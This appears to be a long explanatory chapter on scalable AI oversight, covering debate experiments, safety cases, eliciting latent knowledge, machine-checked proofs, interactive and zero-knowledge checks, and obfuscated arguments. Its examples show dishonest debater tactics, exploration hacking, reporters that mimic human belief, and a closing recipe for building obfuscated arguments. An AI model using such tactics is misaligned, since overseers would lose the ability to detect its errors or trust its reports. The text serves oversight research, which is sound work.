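Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues tested debate in 2019 and 2020 with people in place of AIs. The debaters understood the physics in question well, and the judges did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by whatever means worked.

The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and required careful thought but little mathematics. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

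In the early, free-form debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not do this reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The researchers looked for the tactics that beat the judge and changed the rules to stop them. This method found weaknesses quickly but was not designed to measure how much each rule improved judges' accuracy.

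Their first remedy was to fix the structure of the debate. Under the 2019 rules, each debater makes an argument of two to four short claims and then objects to the other's argument. A debater can concede or contest an objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both sides write at the same time, and both must make their own case, because judges seemed to do worse when the honest debater could only attack the other side's framing of the problem.

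The fixed structure made ambiguity a bigger problem. In one debate about a floating iceberg, a debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the displacement of the ice and air together increased. The debater switched between these two meanings of "displacement" depending on which claim was under attack, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the trick.

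Barnes and colleagues show how cross-examination helps in a debate about how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine. To defend this, the debater claims that there are five up to 10, and that two of those lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the two are 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime is 7. In cross-examination, an earlier copy of the debater has to say what "between" means without knowing which point the opponent will attack, and either answer exposes a mistake. Since the researchers couldn't copy people, they had human debaters go back and replay the debate, or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

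*Debate update* lists further changes:

| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Debaters can argue endlessly about whether a claim counts as "true" | They argue about which of two answers to a question is better |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | Choosing the next point of dispute costs a small part of one's score |
| A debater gains by exaggerating how certain a claim is | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |
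| An honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false | Debaters give the probability of the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |
| The physics question has more than one reasonable meaning | Someone who can't see the debate answers questions about what it means |
| Online workers judge carelessly | Judges must pass a test of attention and reasoning, but get at least one easy physics question wrong |

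The last rule kept out judges who might have known the answers already.

The scoring rule deals with a less obvious problem, which is that a debater can win by exaggerating. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. With the penalty of −log₂ p used above to define usable information, the honest debater's penalty averages about 0.14 bits and the dishonest one's about 0.27, so exaggerating leads to a worse score on average.

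Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and to accept anything both debaters agreed on. This makes judging easier, since catching someone in a lie is simpler than weighing two long arguments. The assumption may be false when two AIs train against each other, because both might lie. In theory this doesn't matter if complete honesty beats every dishonest strategy. But Barnes and colleagues worried that if the judge didn't reliably reward a debater for being somewhat less dishonest, an AI might never learn to be completely honest.

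### Disputing relevance

A debater could also exploit the structured rules without making a false claim. Suppose the coding agent argues that the login change is safe because all 1,400 tests pass and two engineers approved the design. Both claims are true, so an opponent who has to attack one of them will lose, even though the change is unsafe.

*Debate update* deals with this by adding a "meta-debate" question to each round about which answer is better, given that round's questions and answers. The opponent can dispute this question next and argue that none of the tests resets a password. The next round is then about whether the agent's claims support its conclusion. The agent might reply that some tests do cover resets, and the dispute could end with the judge reading one test.

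Debaters can therefore contest relevance in the same way as truth, by breaking the disagreement into smaller claims. But the judge must then be able to understand inferences as well as facts, because in any round the judge may have to decide whether a handful of claims, taken together, support a conclusion.

No judge could decide that for 900 claims at once. If each argument used four claims, the debaters would need four layers of intermediate conclusions to connect all 900 to the claim that the change is safe. Each layer is another place where true claims could fail to support what the agent infers from them.

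The meta-debate question covers only the answers under debate, so it would not expose the kind of slant that Holland, Zhu and Xue analysed, where the winner's choice of true statements influences the judge's opinion about something else.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) aims to remove the 2018 theory's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Under that theory, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to win. With doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater does only a little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less.

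*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws and combine the results statistically. Identifying clear flaws takes human judgement, so with 300 studies, people would have to make 300 judgements. The simplest version of the debate replaces this with three steps.

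1. The first AI writes out everything it does to carry out the instructions, including its prediction of what a human expert would say about each study.
2. The second AI points to one step that it claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking for at most one human judgement. If the step is right, the first AI wins. If not, the second AI wins.

People make at most one judgement, whether there are 300 studies or 30,000. Since people don't always agree, a fuller version has the first AI predict the probability that a person would say yes. The two AIs then use a joint coin-flipping procedure to draw an answer with that probability. The second AI can challenge a probability it thinks is wrong, in which case the judge collects several human judgements to check whether the prediction was close enough.

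For the version in which human judgements don't vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following about any procedure that takes T steps and S units of memory:

- The honest debater's work is O(T log T).
- The judge's work is O(S log T).
- The number of human judgements is O(1).

O(T log T) means "at most a constant multiple of T log T" for large problems, and O(1) means that the number has a fixed limit, however long the procedure is. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the honest debater does around 20 million steps of work, up to a constant factor.

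In this version, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgements vary, the honest debater wins with a probability above one half under further assumptions, and repeating the debate can raise that probability. The researchers also formalised this result in Lean 4, a programming language for checking proofs.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* and the 2023 paper both count human judgements, while *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of the debate the judge has to read. It defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. The basic method is the same: Alice writes out a calculation, Bob points to an alleged error, and the judge looks only there.

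People make these judgements only during training. When someone uses the trained system, the second AI still checks the first, and the user trusts the result unless the second AI points out a flaw. The user may therefore act on an answer without seeing any of the argument for it.

The first AI, however, has to write out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. In the 2025 code example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the AI would have to document completely how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. They call this a significant sacrifice. Writing out the argument may also be impossible if the AI relies on a shortcut it learned from a vast amount of data, because the version people could judge might be about as long as the data.

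Recursive debate would require far fewer steps than doubly-efficient debate. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 smaller steps that a person could judge. Doubly-efficient debate requires all million of the smaller steps, while recursive debate requires only the original 1,000 and the expansion of the one in dispute, or 2,000 in total. But the second AI may be able to work out that one of the original steps is false without being able to work out which, and then it can't choose the right one to expand. If all million smaller steps are written out, it can search them for the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes doubly-efficient debate as suitable for debaters with limited computing power, but for a narrower class of problems.

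### What debate still needs

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of one for an AI that learns through debate and then does research inside an AI company. The AI works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people one or two weeks, and staff reset the data centre after each run.

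The sketch compares debate with a process that would take too much work to carry out, in which debaters spell out every argument and counterargument, and judges rule on every path through them. UK AISI has to show that debate would give nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process would nearly always be right.

The answers will match only if the debaters play close to their best. A model might avoid making a strong counterargument in training so that training doesn't reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI had ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. Debate must also stop a dishonest AI from winning with an obfuscated argument. To prevent this, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion.

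The imagined process could be wrong if judges make systematic errors. Random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters could learn to exploit a bias that most judges share. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The judgements would also come from a model that simulates people, so that simulation must be accurate.

Understanding each step may also not be enough because a debater could define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each looks right by itself but the argument is invalid. A judge who sees only one subclaim cannot notice this. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not, and UK AISI hopes that later methods will combine the two.

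Even if all this worked, the AI would sometimes be wrong, so the sketch covers only settings where a few errors can't do serious harm. If the AI errs in one action in 1,000 and takes 2,000 actions in a run, it will make two errors on average. That might be acceptable if sabotaging the research took 50 bad actions, but not if it took one. UK AISI cautiously assumes that each error is as harmful as it could be. It also plans to keep training the AI while it is in use, so that its error rate doesn't rise. The institute itself judged that the argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

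Even if all these requirements were met, the judge would still not understand the login change, and this form of debate isn't designed to provide that understanding. Bowman describes the more ambitious hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, the process ends with a human who "fully understood why that answer is correct". The judge in the library dispute knows why one claim about a version number is correct. That is enough to reward the right AI, but it would not help an engineer who had to repair the login system a year later.

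## The view that only the question and the answer must be understood

An overseer can check an argument, whole or step by step, only if there is one. People often know things without having an argument for them. Someone who recognises an old friend in a crowd is almost certainly right, but couldn't write down reasons that would let a stranger pick out the same face. Doctors and engineers gain much of their knowledge in the same way, through long practice, and a neural network also learns from examples.

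Suppose the company's AI has learned to recognise flawed code changes in this way, and it flags 50 new changes. In earlier trials, nine in ten of the changes it flagged were flawed. But it can give a checkable argument for only 10 of the 50, and those 10 are all flawed. If the reviewer ignores every warning without an argument, the other 40 changes go into use, and about 35 of them are flawed. The legibility tax in prover-verifier games is a similar loss.

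Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how large the loss could be in science. They compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would cost significantly more to train. The best way to make progress in biology might then be to train networks that predict well, even if people knew nothing else about them. Asking experts for their reasons may not help either, since those reasons may not match any argument a layperson can follow.

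If the overseer has to understand only the question and the answer, they need some other reason to believe the answer. One possibility is to get the AI to report honestly what it knows.

### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, who worked at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, use as their main example an AI that guards a diamond. It controls a building full of sensors and machinery. Its core is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a planned sequence of actions. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Many of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the video.

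One plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake. The camera would still show what looks like a diamond, and people would approve the plan. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have computed that a fake would be on the pedestal, so in some sense it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such information. The owner would need to understand only the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" and the answer "no" to reject the plan, without knowing how the thief got in.

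Developers could give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions using the same internal computations. They would train the reporter on simple cases in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it stayed honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts into words what the predictor has computed about the diamond. The human simulator answers with what a person who saw the video would believe.

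| What happens | Is the diamond there? Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last case. If developers leave such cases out of the training data, both reporters get a perfect score. If one is included by mistake, a person labels it "yes", and training favours the simulator.

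Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would produce the simulator or a different reporter. They want a training method that would still work on an AI far more capable than people, so they reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure, even though it might work well for years.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Better labels would help if they covered cases that fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the people watching and then record what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copied the observer would get this case wrong, while one that imitated a more thorough person, who checked for all 100, would get it right. Even the second reporter would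 miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

AI assistants might teach people such facts, for instance through debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope. Even then, they argue, teaching people everything the predictor knows could take much more computing power than training the predictor did, as in the protein example. Developers with a limited budget could teach people only part of what the predictor knows, and a reporter that simulated these better-informed people would again pass every test.

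Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to make training prefer the translator when both reporters give the same answers.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of how people reason | With a large enough predictor, translation is even more complex |
| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be easy in the training cases |
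| Relying on the last things the predictor computes | The translator can learn of the theft before the predictor has finished the video | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear that a theft will happen |
| Inconsistent answers in similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where people could see it | A bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent |

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's knowledge can remain accessible when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, usually recovered the model's knowledge whatever the model wrote, especially when they read its middle layers. But the researchers could score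 the probes because they knew the right answers. They could not have done so on questions that would fool everyone, which are the ones the vault's owner cares about.

In the login case, the reviewer could ask, "Can someone who logged in before a password reset still use the account afterwards?" A direct translator would say yes. A human simulator would say no, because that is what a reviewer would conclude after an hour with the code. The reviewer understands the question and either answer, but has to trust that training produced the direct translator rather than the human simulator. The reviewer must also think to ask about resets.

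### Judging the background knowledge

Under imitative generalisation, people would judge what the AI has learned from its data, rather than each of its answers. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the aim is to give overseers access to all the knowledge their models have, so that a model can't deceive them with plans whose consequences only it understands.

The method searches for a readable statement, z, that would help people make good predictions. It can score each candidate with the same logarithmic penalty that defines usable information:

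−log₂ P(z) − Σᵢ log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the statement z before seeing the data. Each xᵢ is a past case and yᵢ is its outcome. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability the person would give that outcome if they took z to be true. The search looks for the z with the lowest total. Nobody could judge every candidate, so a model learns to predict the human judgements.

Suppose the data are 100 past code changes, and people know which were flawed. Two candidate statements might score as follows.

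| Statement | Plausibility | Penalty for implausibility | Penalty on the 100 outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that leave old sessions open are usually flawed | 1 in 16 | 4 bits | 40 bits | 44 bits |
| Changes submitted on a Tuesday are usually flawed | About 1 in a million | 20 bits | 35 bits | 55 bits |

The Tuesday rule fits the past data better, so training on the data alone would select it. People would reject it because they know that the day of the week is unlikely to matter, and they would use the other statement to judge new changes. In this way people supervise how the AI's knowledge carries over to cases for which nobody has the answer.

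The overseer has to understand the statement and how it bears on the question, as well as the question and answer themselves. This is easy when the statement is one sentence, but what a model learns from millions of code changes might fill a library. People might not be able to divide up the work of judging its plausibility, because its parts might depend on one another in complicated ways. A person with AI assistants might at least be able to judge whether a single edit made the whole more or less plausible. Imitative generalisation is still closer to a research proposal than to an algorithm someone could run.

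Christiano and colleagues raise a further problem, which they call ontology mismatch. The statement that predicts the video best might describe only the positions of atoms and never mention diamonds or thieves. People could use it to predict every image from the camera and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. They would first have to work out which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond, and a reporter that did this for them could again be a human simulator.

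### Proofs that nobody has read

Some answers do have an argument, but it is far too long to read. A computer can check the argument if every step follows strict logical rules. Mathematicians now often write such proofs in Lean, the language that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used for their result on debate. Lean's kernel, a small part of the software, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement written in it, so a person still has to understand that statement and the definitions it uses.

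On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Someone has to read the arguments for the others, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

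Even when a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, the two may not match. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper and as Lean code. A team led by the Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the Lean code did not faithfully translate Lemma 8.6, one of the paper's intermediate results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, though not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

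The code is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But anyone who reads the paper to find out why it is true may be studying an argument that Lean has not checked. The paper is also hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that it "is not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

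### Seventeen million lines

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every five seconds, without stopping, would take about 2.7 years. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct on four grounds in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

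| What has to be true | How they established it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file |
| The code proves that statement and not a similar one | Two independent tools compared the statements |
| Every step is valid | Several independent programs checked the exported proof |

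Only the first of these required anyone to understand any mathematics. The rest depends on software. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone could also cheat by adding an axiom that assumed the conclusion. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ruled this out by confirming that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

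So mathematicians have very good evidence for a theorem whose proof nobody fully understands. Alpöge admitted that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports his colleagues' reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right, but said mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

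Unlike Maynard, an overseer usually doesn't know the answer and has to act on it, so the certificate is more useful to the overseer than the explanation. Without either, outsiders have very little basis for judging the answer. In October, for example, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on firm mathematical foundations. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

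Lean began as a tool for verifying software, so the company could ask the coding agent for a machine-checked proof that no session opened before a password reset can reach the account afterwards. The reviewer would read that one statement and none of the 6,000 lines. But the reviewer would need to know that "session" in the formal statement covers people logged in through the phone app, and that the live system behaves as the proof assumes. Somebody would also have to think of the right statement to prove. A proof that nobody can log in without the right password would be valid and easy to understand, but the thief would still have access through a session opened before the reset.

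As proofs become easier to produce, mathematicians may spend more of their effort choosing what to prove. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warns in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that proofs could soon arrive faster than people can review them. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter. And most questions in medicine, or about which supplier to choose, have no formal statement that a computer could check.

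### Random checks

In an interactive proof, the overseer gains confidence by asking questions. A standard illustration involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind man who doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and holds them out again. A friend with normal sight then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ as long as he understands the test, even though they still look the same to him and he doesn't understand colour.

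*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out when a person could question a chatbot in this way. The aim is "verifiability without transparency", which means deciding whether to accept a claim without seeing inside the model or reconstructing how it reached its answer. The person checks one detail at a time and fixes in advance how much evidence is enough. They accept the claim once the passed checks add up to that amount, and reject it if any check fails or they run out of rounds. The guarantee against false claims has two main conditions:

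- There is a known limit on how often a check would pass a false claim, whatever the AI says.
- There is a known limit on how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out a check.

If both hold, the person can cap the chance of ever accepting a false claim, even if the AI adapts its answers to the questions. A question that only asks for clarification doesn't count as evidence. Follow-up questions can depend on what the AI has said, as long as each round has a fixed chance of using a standard check, such as one chosen at random.

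The paper's example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements about speakers and rooms and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/J, which could be as low as 1% for 100 requirements.

More checks catch more false claims, but they also make it more likely that a true claim is wrongly rejected. Suppose the organiser never overlooks a conflict but mistakenly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule. The number of random checks needed then depends on how many requirements a bad schedule breaks.

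| Requirements that a bad schedule breaks | Random checks needed | Chance that a good schedule passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| 20 in 100 | 14 | 87% |
| 50 in 100 | 5 | 95% |

If there is only one conflict, random checking is worse than going through all 100 requirements once. Random checking works well only when a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks. That isn't true of the 900 claims about the login change, where a single false claim could hide the flaw. A debate would rely on the opponent to find that claim.

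Some problems allow checks that expose any error with high probability. To check a claimed product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers, one can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree. If the product is wrong anywhere, the results disagree at least half the time. The paper gives a case in which five such checks are reliable enough, but a person who put the same effort into multiplying the matrices directly would make too many mistakes. It assumes how demanding each task is rather than measuring this with people. In its simulations, a language model took the role of the human checker on difficult exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

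So the overseer has to understand each check and have good reason to believe that false claims would often fail it. A chatbot user who asks a few sensible questions and gets sensible answers usually has no such reason.

### Checking a claim without seeing the evidence

The colour-blind man learns that the balls differ, but not which one is red. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, and they can construct such proofs for a very wide range of ordinary computations. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether an AI could also give such proofs for claims that depend on human judgement or a physical measurement.

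In one of their two examples, an AI designs a drug. A possible business partner wants evidence that the molecule has the claimed properties, but its structure is a trade secret. In the other, an AI drafts an assessment that an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know whether a physician's judgement supports the assessment, without seeing the medical records.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can do this for all such claims, even if the checker may take much longer than the original computation. They simplify the drug example to a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, where 0 means a pass. The seller claims to know a molecule whose row is all zeros. The buyer can run any test but must name the molecule to do so.

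Now suppose that no molecule passes every test. A dishonest seller picks one at random and behaves exactly as an honest seller would if that molecule had passed them all. A buyer who never tests that molecule can't tell the two sellers apart. To test it, the buyer has to know its structure, so a reliable method must reveal the secret.

Adding an opposing debater doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only the debater defending the claim knows it, the opponent and the judge can pool what they see and act as a single buyer, so the same proof applies.

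The proof treats test results as independent random bits. Real chemistry is more regular, so private proofs may still be possible for some real claims. The result also concerns seeing the evidence rather than understanding it. A buyer who sent the molecule to a laboratory and was told that it passed would have seen its structure, even if they did not understand it.

Chiesa and colleagues get around the problem by having the laboratory or physician sign each answer with a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The AI then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds signed answers supporting its claim. The buyer can check this proof quickly, without running any tests, and learns nothing else about the molecule. The method could help with oversight even when nothing is secret, because it doesn't require an honest opponent or a computation that tolerates some wrong answers.

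In exchange, the buyer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private. A signature also shows only who made a judgement, not whether it was sound. If a security engineer wrongly signed a statement that password resets close old sessions, the coding agent could give a valid proof that the login change was safe even if it wasn't.

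## Whether a flaw can be found in an argument too large to read

A judge who looks at only one step of an argument depends on the debaters to choose the right step. Suppose the coding agent defends the login change with its 900 claims, one of which is false. Both AIs have seen enough code changes to recognise that this change is unsafe, but neither knows which claim is false. The judge can check any claim the debaters pick, but will almost always find it true.

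By the end of their 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues had met this problem, which they described as arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Under their rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win by making up a very large, slightly flawed argument. A year later, in *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and said they had no fix for them. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating physics in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose.

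### What the judge sees

An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion, and both debaters know the argument is flawed, but neither can find the flaw. Only a few of its steps are wrong, and there are too many steps to find the wrong ones by checking at random. A sound argument can be just as large and just as easy to invalidate with a few errors, so a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains errors without saying where.

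| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is true | The conclusion is false |
| What the defender says | A flaw is unlikely, so trust the argument | The same |
| What the opponent says | There is probably a flaw, but I can't find it | The same |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is correct | It is almost always correct |

The judge can't see the first row, and the difference in the last row shows up only after a great many checks.

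No simple rule for the judge solves this. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever an opponent insists it has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat any long argument, however sound. The judge could also declare a draw, but UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force one. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that forced draws worried her just as much as dishonest debaters winning, because a method whose debates all end in draws is useless.

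Obfuscation also defeats the rule that a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose the next point of dispute. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can do this a few times, because it regains the lost score when it reaches a clear error. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument never reaches one. But an honest debater attacking an obfuscated argument will hardly ever reach one either, so the rule no longer distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones.

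### Factoring RSA-2048

*Debate update* illustrates the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a primality test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. In its example, two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater says that it does, because a test indicates that the number isn't prime. To show that the test can be trusted, the debater gives a two-part proof, arguing first that a certain lemma, or intermediate result, is true, and second that the lemma implies the test identifies such numbers correctly.

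The dishonest debater says that it doesn't, picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

If both claims were true, the number would have no factors. The dishonest debater chooses X so that both claims look equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which. If it always knew which part of the range to attack, it could keep halving the range and would reach the smaller factor after about 1,024 rounds. Knowing where to attack is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

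The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its parts must be wrong but it is too hard to tell which. If the debaters keep splitting both arguments, the honest one leads to steps that are always correct, while the dishonest one leads to steps such as "there is no factor in this narrow range", which are false only in the rare case that the range contains one.

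Barnes and Christiano don't believe this particular argument would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that a mistake in a proof about a primality test would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, whereas the honest debater couldn't be expected to find the factors. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments of this form. But they think more realistic arguments are harder to tell apart, and note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

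### Physics arguments

Barnes and Christiano believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They drew three of these arguments as trees, for questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each point in a tree is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the points below it are its subquestions. The dishonest answers to the subquestions should together imply the dishonest answer above them. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to the first two subquestions should imply that the answer to the main question is "It speeds up".

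Such a tree is flawed if any of these implications fails, or if any dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. At every early branch, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every point. One reader of the post noticed that, in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had spread their doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, the way someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater understood the physics, but this hadn't helped them locate the error.

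Honest arguments can be long too, so a judge can't reliably recognise an obfuscated argument by its length. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of an honest tree for a question they called "Switch", and it already had about 30 points. On the final step where the debaters disagreed most, one was 96% confident and the other roughly 100%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. In an honest tree about icebergs, one step relied on quotations from Wikipedia, and the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the part in the air.

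Asking whether a debater's argument matches how it reached its answer doesn't help either. Honest debaters often use intuitions and shortcuts that a judge has no reason to trust. They have to justify these or leave them out, and either way the argument they present differs from their own reasoning.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

*Debate update* gives a recipe that works whether or not the answer is true:

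1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should help to establish the answer if the judge accepts it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Do the same again for whichever of these the opponent disputes.

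For the login change, the subclaim might be that the server-side code handles sessions correctly. The agent then defends both that subclaim and the claim that the whole change is safe if the server-side code is right. If the agent has no idea whether the flaw is in the server-side code or elsewhere, it can't tell which claim is false, and neither can an equally capable opponent.

Formal logic makes the recipe exact. The expression P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and it is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend, and let A be a claim that is as likely to be true as false. The debater argues for F with two claims:

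- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If A is true, (2) is false, because F is false. If A is false, (1) is false and (2) is true. So exactly one of (1) and (2) is false, and identifying the false one requires knowing whether A is true.

The debater then splits each claim again, with the help of two more fifty-fifty claims, B and C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

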